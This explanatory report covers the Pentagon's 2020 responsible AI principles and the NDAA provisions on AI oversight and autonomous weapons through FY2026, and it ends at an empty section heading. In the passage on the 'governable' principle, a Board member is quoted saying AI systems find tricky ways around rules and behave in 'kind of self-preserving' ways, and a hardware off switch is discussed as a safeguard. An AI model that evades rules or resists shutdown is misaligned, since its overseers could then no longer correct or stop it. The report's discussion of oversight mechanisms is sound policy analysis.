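# The Senate Armed Services Committee and the Pentagon's responsible AI principles

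## What are the Pentagon's AI principles, and how were they meant to be carried out?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, known in shorthand as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover all of the department's AI, from software that scans aerial imagery for targets to software that helps decide promotions. They are department policy, not written by Congress, and a secretary of defense can withdraw them.

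If Congress wanted to change that, it would most likely act through its two armed services committees, one in each chamber. The Senate Armed Services Committee ("the committee") oversees the Pentagon and vets the president's nominees for its senior posts. It also writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending, though separate appropriations acts provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so senators with proposals for how the military should behave usually try to attach them to this bill.

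The committee drafts and amends its text in a session called a markup, then sends the bill to the full Senate with a written report. Senators can amend the bill again on the floor. Meanwhile, the House goes through the same steps with its own bill. Senior members of the two committees then negotiate a compromise text, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. A provision that clears the committee can still be removed on the floor or in the negotiation with the House.

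How strongly an instruction binds the Pentagon depends on where it appears. A provision in the final act is law, and the department must follow it until it expires or Congress changes it. Report language, meaning instructions in the committee report that accompanies a bill, is not law, but Pentagon officials usually follow it because the same committee will write next year's bill. Department policy is a weaker constraint still, because the leaders who issue a directive or memo can rewrite it. Codifying a policy means putting it into law, so that the department cannot drop it on its own.

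One such policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, is often confused with the AI principles. Last updated in January 2023, it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the directive does not define precisely. The directive is separate from the principles and older, having first been issued in 2012. The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the principles, pointed out in its *AI Principles* of October 2019 that the directive addresses neither AI as such nor AI outside weapons. It applies to autonomous weapons even if they contain no AI, but not to an AI model that screens officers for promotion.

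### How the Board reached its recommendations

The principles grew out of a protest at Google. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI, possibly for drone strikes, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), Defense Secretary Jim Mattis then asked the Defense Innovation Board (the Board), a panel of outside advisers chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles. Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals.

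The work began in July 2018 and took 15 months. The Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with outside experts. It tested the draft in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise, where participants worked through realistic scenarios for AI in war. More than 100 experts contributed, and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The Board started with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, and ended with five.

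The Defense Innovation Board voted on the principles on October 31, 2019, at Georgetown University. According to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'" of how far the military must be able to shut down an AI system that misbehaves. The members then approved the principles unanimously.

Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, adopted the five principles on February 21, 2020, and the department announced them three days later. Its press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, named the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the department's coordinating office for AI, as the focal point for putting them into practice. Critics had wanted stronger limits, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

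### What each principle means in practice

The adopted text has one sentence per principle. The long supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* is the best guide to what those sentences might mean for a developer or a commander. But it explains the Board's own wording, which the department later changed, and it is not binding because the Board only advises.

**Responsible.** Department personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The Board reasoned that an AI system is a tool without legal or moral standing, so some person has to answer for it. Before any fighting, the people with authority over design, purchasing, testing and training are responsible. During hostilities, commanders and operators are. Afterwards, military justice deals with individuals, and the United States answers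 for wrongful acts under international law. A commander can answer for a system only if she understands it well enough, so the Board wanted her decision to use it to be voluntary, intentional and informed. The Board also worried about AI systems that escalate a confrontation faster than any human can step in. It borrowed the idea of "circuit breakers" from the stock market, where they halt trading when prices hit a preset threshold. A military equivalent might cap the force that a system may use, or require several layers of authorization for certain operations.

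**Equitable.** The department will "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." The Defense Innovation Board avoided the usual word, "fair", because the military does not want its fights to be fair. The Board expected this principle to matter mostly outside combat. For example, a model trained on past promotion records may repeat their biases and hold back the people it was meant to help. Developers would have to check the data for such problems, and personnel would need a way to dispute the software's conclusions about them. The Board did want some deliberate bias, such as targeting systems that favor hitting enemy combatants and sparing civilians.

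**Traceable.** The people who work with an AI system must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. For developers, this largely means keeping records. The Board recommended "datasheets" for datasets, which note who collected the data and how, what they assumed, and when to stop using the data. Once a system is in the field, operators would log who used it and for what purpose. Engineers could also periodically test it on hypothetical cases to see whether it had become biased or brittle. The Board acknowledged that small devices at the front may not have room to store such records.

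**Reliable.** Each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. This may be the hardest of the five principles to satisfy technically. The Board acknowledged that traditional testing is insufficient for a system that keeps learning after deployment, partly because nobody can say exactly where its proper domain of use ends. When many AI systems interact, it said, adequate testing "may in fact be impossible". It proposed matching the effort to the risk. Software that doesn't endanger life, well-being or property might need little or no assurance, while software for missions with lives at stake would need a great deal.

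The **governable** principle requires engineers to build systems that do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated when they behave in unintended ways. Developers would work out beforehand how a system could fail and design it so that an operator can interrupt it safely. The system should detect when it is operating outside its intended domain, then either ask a human for guidance or stop. The Board wrote that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time.

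The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that some principles may override others depending on the context. The adopted text has no rule for deciding which take priority, so a program manager who must choose between full usage logs and a lighter device for soldiers cannot use it to settle the question.

### What the department changed

The adopted principles are not quite the ones that the Board recommended. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, put most of the differences down to lawyers who were fitting the language to the department. In Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) he maintained that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations. The main changes are these:

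| Principle | Board's wording, October 2019 | Adopted wording, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the systems | "relevant personnel" understand the systems |
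| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "ability to disengage or deactivate" after "unintended behavior" |

Some of these changes made the principles firmer. The adopted text replaced the Board's "should" with "will" throughout. Shanahan said the department went further than its advisers on "traceable", because "relevant personnel" includes operators and commanders as well as engineers. He had a point, since the Board's sentence was about how advanced the department's engineering discipline should be, while the adopted one covers how the department develops and deploys its AI capabilities.

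On paper, the department's version of the "equitable" principle covers more kinds of bias than the Board's but requires less to be done about each. The Board wanted developers to avoid bias that would harm people. The department changed "avoid" to "minimize", which is a weaker duty because a developer who has reduced a known bias but left some of it in place can still claim to have complied. It also removed the condition about harm, which was the only phrase explaining why bias matters. Dropping the words "combat or non-combat" had little effect, since the department applies all five principles to both.

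The change that drew attention was to the "governable" principle. According to Klare, the original text mentioned only the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that showed unintended behavior. Some Board members thought this left too much to chance. Board member Danny Hillis, co-founder of the technology company Applied Invention, pressed for a reliable off switch. AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules", he said in remarks that Federal News Network reported, and some of what they do is "kind of self-preserving". Milo Medin, a Google vice president, said a switch might use separate hardware to watch the software and make sure it never does certain things.

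In a footnote, the Defense Innovation Board gave the opposing argument that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the military, which already has non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point. The members settled on "human or automated" disengagement. The department then deleted those three words, which roughly restored the text from before the amendment.

The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because the Board had written "or", so a system with only an automatic cutoff would have met its version too. But the change removed the only mention of a human shutting the system off, which a later reviewer could have cited to ask where the human was. The department also deleted "escalatory". Unintended escalation surely still counts as unintended behavior, but Klare notes that this danger most concerned arms control specialists, above all in a nuclear crisis.

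A less conspicuous change to the "responsible" principle arguably matters more than either of these. The Board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, but the adopted text extends that responsibility only as far as their use. An officer who followed every procedure for using a system that then killed the wrong people would have a better defense under the adopted wording, though the law of war and other laws would still apply.

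### From principles to tasks

For more than a year the principles had a coordinating office but no department-wide plan. That changed on May 26, 2021, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, signed a memorandum on responsible AI (the 2021 memo). In the memo, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles, with only trivial changes of wording, and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out:

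- **Governance:** structures for oversight and accountability, both across the department and inside each of its components.
- **Warfighter trust:** training for the people who use AI, and a testing framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and guidance for managing risk from the start of an AI project to its end.
- **Requirements validation:** responsible AI as part of the formal statement of what a new capability must be able to do.
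- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with allies, universities and industry, and work on international norms.
- **Workforce:** hiring, training and keeping people who know the subject.

The principles describe properties that an AI system, or the people around it, should have, while the tenets name the parts of the bureaucracy that have to change before anyone can expect those properties.

Hicks put the JAIC in charge of coordinating the work. Its director was to work through a Responsible AI Working Council, whose members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equal rank. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and many Pentagon offices, including the general counsel, the inspector general and the office for operational testing. Hicks gave offices 14 days to name their representatives. The council then had 120 days to report on how to build responsible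 AI into acquisition, and 150 days to finish a department-wide strategy and implementation pathway.

Hicks signed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the 2022 pathway) in June 2022, about eight months after the 150-day deadline passed in late October 2021. By then the department had folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the coordinating role. The CDAO counts more than 60 "lines of effort" in the pathway. They are grouped under the six tenets, with a goal for each tenet and an office responsible for each task. The goal for warfighter trust, for instance, is for operators to become familiar enough with AI systems to have justified confidence in them.

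The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the AI they work with, and the workforce tenet covers the skills this takes. In the 2021 memo, the Department of Defense told the Working Council to identify those skills, draw up a framework for managing talent, and present the result to the Deputy's Workforce Council by October 1, 2021, with the JAIC's director coordinating the work. The pathway then repeated the principle's language almost exactly in its workforce goal, which was for every member of the department's AI workforce to have an appropriate understanding of AI for their duties. Each step makes sense, but the 2021 task ended in a presentation, which the Working Council could deliver on time without anyone checking whether the operators of a particular system understood it.

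The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023 and calls the pathway's "cornerstone", is the part of the pathway that applies most directly to individual projects. It contains guidance, assessments and software tools that project teams can work through, with concrete questions to answer at each stage of designing, testing and fielding an AI system.

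## What has Congress required of the Pentagon on responsible AI?

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for studies, reports and new internal bodies, and has let the department decide what responsible AI means. None of the NDAAs for fiscal years 2019 to 2026 puts the five principles into law. The only outright ban among the provisions below concerns Chinese software.

Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year it covers, so the 2019 act became law in August 2018 and the 2026 act in December 2025. Most of the reports go to the "congressional defense committees", which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

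| Kind | Provision | What it orders | Who must act or report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 2021 act, section 235 | Assess whether the department can ensure that the AI it acquires is ethically and responsibly developed | Secretary of defense | By June 30, 2021 |
| Study | 2024 act, section 1545 | Study weaknesses in the privacy, security and accuracy of military AI | Secretary | By December 22, 2024 |
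| Report | 2024 act, section 251 | Brief Congress on changes to Directive 3000.09 | Secretary | Within 30 days of a change |
| Report | 2025 act, section 1066 | List lethal autonomous weapons by review status | Secretary | Yearly from December 31, 2025; ends December 31, 2029 |
| Report | 2026 act, section 1061 | Notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Secretary | Within 30 days of a waiver |
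| Process | 2019 act, section 238 | Develop ethical and legal policies for AI in operations | Senior official for AI | Related study within one year |
| Process | 2021 act, section 233 | Create an outside board to advise on AI, including its ethics | Board of advisors | Yearly reports until September 30, 2024 |
| Process | 2024 act, section 1521 | Create a council to oversee ethical use of AI | The council | First report by June 19, 2024, then at least every 18 months |
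| Process | 2024 act, section 1544 | Check AI against a responsible AI framework, and fix or stop using what fails | Secretary | By April 20, 2024; briefing by May 20 |
| Process | 2026 act, section 1533 | Build an assessment framework and apply it to major AI systems | Secretary | Four steps from June 1, 2026 to January 1, 2028 |
| Process | 2026 act, section 1535 | Plan for AI more advanced than any that exists | Deputy secretary | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |
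| Prohibition | 2026 act, section 1532 | Keep out AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer | Secretary | Case-by-case waivers possible |

From the 2021 act on, Congress has attached no penalty for missed deadlines to any of the studies, reports or processes in the table. By contrast, Section 1509 of the 2026 act limits spending on a Pentagon project to connect its command networks until the secretary delivers a framework for the investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act's provisions on responsible AI have no such condition.

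### Fiscal years 2019 to 2023: ethics as a subject for study

Congress raised the ethics of military AI before the Pentagon had any AI principles. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 required the defense secretary to put a senior official in charge of AI. According to Inside Global Tech (2018), a law firm's blog, that official had to complete a study of the technology within a year and work with others on "ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI in operational situations. The U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the version it passed in June, already had a section with the same title as Section 238.

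At first the official had to carry out these duties only "to the degree practicable". Congress struck that phrase in section 232 of the 2021 act, as the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) shows. (AGORA is an archive of AI laws kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, at Georgetown University.)

By then the department had adopted its principles, and section 235 of the same act dealt with whether it could apply them when buying AI. The secretary had 180 days to assess whether the department had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that its suppliers developed AI ethically and responsibly. The assessment had to cover whether people with ethical, legal and technical training were in the right jobs, and whether they had a say in the buying process. The department then had to brief Congress on how it kept its AI work consistent with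 its "ethical artificial intelligence standards". That phrase presumably means the 2020 principles, though the section doesn't name them. The Congressional Record (2020) lists a section with the same title in the House's bill that July.

Section 235 has a weakness that recurs in the 2026 act. The briefing was due 30 days after the secretary completed the assessment, so a secretary who never finished it would never owe the briefing. The section also didn't require the department to change anything after a bad result. If the department found that it lacked the experts to judge what it was buying, it could keep buying, but it had to describe any remedies so far and any extra resources it needed.

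Section 233 created a board of outside experts to advise the JAIC, then the department's AI center, on ethics and other subjects. In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), Alka Patel, who led the center's AI ethics work, welcomed both sections as support for putting the principles into practice. The board had some independence because its members came from universities and companies and it reported to Congress every year. But the secretary chose the members, and they could only advise.

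The acts from the surrounding years addressed the subject less fully. The 2020 act required regular reports on the JAIC, and the 2021 act required those reports to cover the department's work on AI standards as well. Section 7224 of the 2023 act directed the White House budget office to consider the AI principles in an earlier executive order, but it concerned the government at large. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists it among provisions unrelated to the Defense Department.

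### Fiscal year 2024: fix it or stop using it

Section 1544 of the 2024 act goes furthest, requiring the department to check whether an AI technology complies with a testing framework that "operationalizes responsible artificial intelligence principles". If the technology fails, the department must report the problem and fix it. If the fix doesn't work, the department must stop using the technology until it finds a fix that works. The text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023).

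If a model that screens officers for promotion were biased against some of them, the 2020 principles alone would say that its managers should take "deliberate steps" to minimize the bias, and the managers could argue that they had. Under section 1544, the department would have to switch the model off if the framework set a limit on bias and the model still exceeded it after repairs.

The act leaves the framework to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office also promotes the use of AI across the department. The officer could choose a demanding framework or an easy one. When writing the criteria, the secretary has to consider the department's existing similar criteria, which presumably include the Responsible AI Toolkit released a month before the act became law. The section also doesn't specify who should receive the reports about noncompliant technology. Congress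 was to get a briefing on the whole effort within 150 days of enactment. Unlike the briefing in section 235, this one had a fixed date, so the department could not delay it by leaving the work unfinished.

The same section ordered department-wide guidance on enforcing policies for ethical AI and on finding and reducing bias. It also told the secretary to clarify the role of human oversight when AI generates "offensive or lethal courses of action" for tactical operations. This covers more than autonomous weapons, because it includes software that only proposes an attack to an officer. Both chambers' bills included versions of section 1544, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*.

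Section 1521, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*, created a council of senior officials under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to oversee "responsible, coordinated, and ethical" use of data and AI. It must meet at least twice a year and issue guidance on ethical requirements and unintended bias. It must also review AI funding to make sure each investment follows every applicable department policy on AI, which would include the 2020 principles, but only "to the extent the head of the Council considers necessary".

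### Autonomous weapons: briefings, lists and notices

Congress has been more specific about Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, where it mainly wanted information. DefenseScoop (2023), a defense technology news site, reported in December 2023 that the department, after updating the directive that January, would not confirm whether any weapon had entered the review process.

Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the secretary to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the briefing need only describe the change and give the reasons for it. Because the briefing can come after the change, lawmakers may learn of it only once it is in force. *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package of House amendments, includes a similar proposal from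 Representative Andy Kim. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. Any change Hegseth makes will require a briefing within 30 days.

A year later Congress asked about the weapons themselves. Under section 1066 of the 2025 act, which appears in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary must send the defense committees an annual report with four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

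- those that senior officials have approved, with dates;
- those that received a waiver from senior review, with dates;
- those still under review;
- those that failed to win approval.

The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and the secretary could decide how far back it went. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) called this notable for public transparency. However, section 1066 does not require anyone to publish the reports, which limits their value for transparency. The lists also leave out AI that recommends targets for a human to approve, although the 2020 principles cover it.

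A related Senate amendment that year would have required the department to create a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons. In the compromise, negotiators left that choice to the secretary, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days when senior review of a weapon is waived. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive review when there is an "urgent military need", and under the 2025 act Congress might not have heard about a waiver until the next annual report. The new requirement is in title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law, and has no end date. The text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, also applies to any successor directive, so the department cannot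 avoid the requirement by replacing the current one. However, if the department abolished senior review altogether, it would have no waivers to report.

The section also adds legal reviews to the annual lists. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reads this as giving lawmakers visibility into the department's legal analysis. That seems a little generous, since under the amendment lawmakers learn which weapons are in legal review, failed it or received a waiver from it, but the department does not have to share the lawyers' reasoning.

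*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), identifies another gap. The department must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it doesn't have to give notice again if it extends the waiver. Because each annual report covers only the period since the last one, an old waiver could stay in effect for years without being reported again.

### Fiscal year 2026: whose ethical principles?

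Section 1533 of the 2026 act is the most ambitious attempt so far to make the department assess its AI uniformly. It sets up a cross-functional team, with members from many parts of the department, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with rules for performance, documentation, testing and security, and create procedures for approving particular uses of AI.

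*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), as published by ETO AGORA, requires the framework to include "compliance with ethical principles regarding the use of artificial intelligence models", a phrase that does not name the 2020 principles. The Congressional Research Service's summary says "DOD's ethical AI principles", which is a sensible guess at what lawmakers meant but goes beyond the law. Congress could have been more specific, as a Senate bill pending in June 2026 is. The bill ties its definition to the February 2020 principles as they were worded at the start of 2025, so the department could not change its legal duty by rewriting them.

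The vaguer wording matters because the team works for a secretary with his own view of the subject. In January 2026 Hegseth said that "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" were a core part of the department's definition of responsible AI. In his AI strategy, as Kraus describes it, he also treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and creates a Barrier Removal Board to target whatever delays AI adoption. Kraus thinks the framework may put less emphasis on safety than the statute suggests. The team could still adopt the 2020 principles in full, but section 1533 does not require it to.

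The section sets four deadlines. The secretary had to establish the team by June 1, 2026, and has until January 1, 2027, to name "functional leads", organizations that take charge of AI in their fields. The framework is due on June 1, 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so a framework that takes 18 months to write may be out of date when it is finished.

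Only "major" systems have to go through the assessment. A system counts as major if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm;
- at least 500 people in the department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training, planning or the department's other functions, and is past the research and testing stage.

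A targeting tool with 300 users would not qualify, even if its mistakes could be lethal, while a personnel tool with thousands of users easily could. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the excluded systems may include some of the most powerful and hardest to monitor, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) describes section 1533 as creating mandatory assessment and oversight. The assessment is mandatory for major systems, but Congress set no minimum standard and no consequence for failing. On this point the section is weaker than section 1544 of the 2024 act, which requires the department to stop using AI that nobody can fix. Section 1533 neither repeals nor mentions that requirement, so the requirement presumably still applies, and the department could have two frameworks for the same systems.

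Congress is also supposed to receive a briefing within 30 days after the department completes each of the four steps. As with section 235 in 2021, the briefing deadline depends on when the department finishes the work. If the department misses the deadline for the framework, section 1533 does not require it to tell Congress.

The proposal for the team appears to have come from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) reported it as part of the committee's bill in July 2025, while a list of AI provisions in a House Armed Services Committee draft includes nothing similar.

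Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that could do most of the mental work people do. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the services' second-ranking officers sit on it. Congress made this committee compulsory, whereas the 2021 act had only allowed the secretary to form a similar one on emerging technology, under a provision that expired in 2024.

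The steering committee's strategy must set out "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse. It must also assess whether humans can override the AI by technical or other means. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) calls for preserving human decision-making only "to the extent practical", a qualifier similar to one that Congress removed from section 238 in 2021. An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to Kraus, but the final act leaves the term undefined. The committee can therefore decide when a system is close enough to AGI to need special treatment.

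The deputy secretary must report the findings, including the resources the department will need, by January 31, 2027, as Harper (2025) noted before the bill passed. The department has to publish the unclassified part, which makes this report easier for outsiders to check than the lists of autonomous weapons. But the steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet just three or four times before the report is due. They fear that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who would satisfy Congress's requirements and leave the harder disagreements for later.

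It was still unclear in mid-2026 whether the department had met the first deadlines. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the steering committee existed by April 1 or had met. They do not treat this as a warning sign, because the act does not require the department to announce either. If the department set up the section 1533 team by June 1, it owed the defense committees a briefing, but no one has to make the briefing public.

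The act's rules on AI security may fare better. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) describes a cybersecurity policy for AI that is due within 180 days of enactment. Section 1513 extends security requirements to contractors. Kraus sees security as one area where Congress and Hegseth's Pentagon largely agree.

### What the committee can ask for without a law

The Senate Armed Services Committee can press the department without a statute. In July 2025 it used report language to call for guidance on the Pentagon's many data and AI projects, as Maher reported. It can also call officials to hearings. Nominees for senior posts answer long written questionnaires from the committee before their confirmation hearings, and a senator can use these to ask whether a nominee will keep the 2020 principles. The answer has no legal force, but a nominee who said yes and later dropped the principles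 would have to explain the change to the same senators.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a staff-level briefing within 60 days on plans for the AI Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik and colleagues found this encouraging, since sustained attention from even one or two members could keep the work a priority at the Pentagon. However, the topics Banks suggested were about competition with China.

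## Could anyone enforce the principles?

Pentagon leaders can enforce the 2020 principles on the people who work for them. Outsiders can enforce them only where Congress has written part of their content into law, as it did with the "fix it or stop using it" rule in section 1544 of the 2024 act. Critics have several objections to this arrangement, some stronger than others. In 2026 the secretary also had priorities other than the principles.

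### A secretary can change them alone

Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, says in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Pentagon directives "can be reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised by the executive branch". The principles are at least as easy to change, because Mark Esper adopted them on his own authority and any successor can withdraw them the same way.

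Until a secretary does that, though, the principles bind department personnel. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a firmer document, also incorporates their text and requires adherence to the 2022 pathway. Senior officials who review autonomous weapons therefore have grounds to send back any that ignore the principles. In 2023, the Department of Defense described this review as an addition to the testing and oversight it requires for every weapon. But the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive about as easily as the principles.

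A similar set of safeguards has already been rescinded. In 2024 the Biden White House issued AI guidance for national security agencies, known as National Security Memorandum 25, which called for evaluations by an independent reviewing authority and for whistleblower mechanisms. Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, described its fate as uncertain in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Six months later President Trump rescinded the guidance in one sentence of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

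The 2020 principles have lasted longer. Esper adopted them in Trump's first term, Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them under Biden, and neither of the two big military AI orders of 2026 revokes them.

### Wording that is hard to test

The "responsible" principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the "traceable" principle for an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but neither gives a measure of what is appropriate. Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same problem, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive's 2023 update left key terms ambiguous.

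In the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it, according to a New Yorker report cited by Small Wars Journal. The principles don't settle whether four clicks amount to appropriate judgment, which depends on what the operator reads and checks between them.

Some of the vagueness is hard to avoid. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University who favors guardrails, told Small Wars Journal that such terms are open to interpretation, and that the argument for building checks into a weapon's design complicates them further. A rule that a person must approve every shot might suit a drone strike planned over several days, but it could make a missile defense system useless because the missile would arrive before anyone approved the shot. Even the basic category is disputed.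 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) maintains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favors updating the existing definitions over starting again.

The objection is also weaker against some principles than others. An inspector could quickly check whether a program has written down "explicit, well-defined uses" for its software, or whether an operator can turn the system off, but would struggle to prove that a colonel had exercised too little care.

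### No penalty and no outside referee

None of the five principles carries a penalty of its own. Tsotniashvili warned that without accountability mechanisms, even a law on human control could preserve only "the appearance of human control", and the principles have less force than a law. Toh wrote that Congress's new AI rules for intelligence agencies could similarly become "another box-checking exercise" unless agencies turn words like "safety" into concrete specifications and have an incentive to take accountability seriously. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit partly meets the need for specifications, but the source of the incentive is less clear.

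The law of war applies whatever the department's AI policy is, and it covers the most serious cases, since a commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime with or without AI. But it doesn't cover a biased promotion model, and it deals poorly with bad record-keeping.

During the US war with Iran, a missile attack killed 175 people, most of them young girls, at a school near a military base. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven targeted the school because its information was outdated, as the site had stopped being part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard by 2016 or earlier. In a Guardian article quoted by Small Wars Journal, Baker blamed people who "failed to update a database". If he is right, the "traceable" principle should have prevented this kind of failure. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended datasheets that state when to stop using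 a dataset.

The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it generally does not treat an honest mistake as a crime. It also focuses on the people who order and carry out attacks. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told the same outlet that as systems become more autonomous, their developers' decisions increasingly drive the outcomes. The principles cover developers, which on paper fills a gap in the law, but they attach no consequences to violations.

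Few independent offices could hold the Pentagon to its principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general can both investigate whether the department has done what it promised, but they can only recommend changes. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people buying them, so it is the natural place to test the "reliable" principle. In this year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Unless Congress refuses the cut, the department will have much less capacity for independent testing just as it tries to field AI faster.

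Defenders of the faster pace say that rules have drawbacks too. In the June memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". A useful system helps nobody during two extra years of review, and soldiers may be worse off without it. The Board had anticipated this objection by proposing to match testing to the risk. Speed is therefore a good reason to exempt a scheduling tool from heavy testing, but a much weaker reason to exempt a tool that picks targets.

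### Little of the evidence is public

Outsiders can read the policies but seldom learn how the department applies them. Human Rights Watch, despite its criticism, credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. According to Lawfare, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials were no more forthcoming after the 2023 update.

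The silence could mean that no weapon needed a review, that officials approved some in secret, or that they waived the requirement. The military has a decent reason not to tell adversaries which autonomous weapons it is about to field. Congress now receives annual lists and notices of waivers, although Toh points out the law doesn't limit the waivers. The lists also don't cover AI outside weapons, such as software that screens officers for promotion.

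### Hegseth's instruction of January 2026

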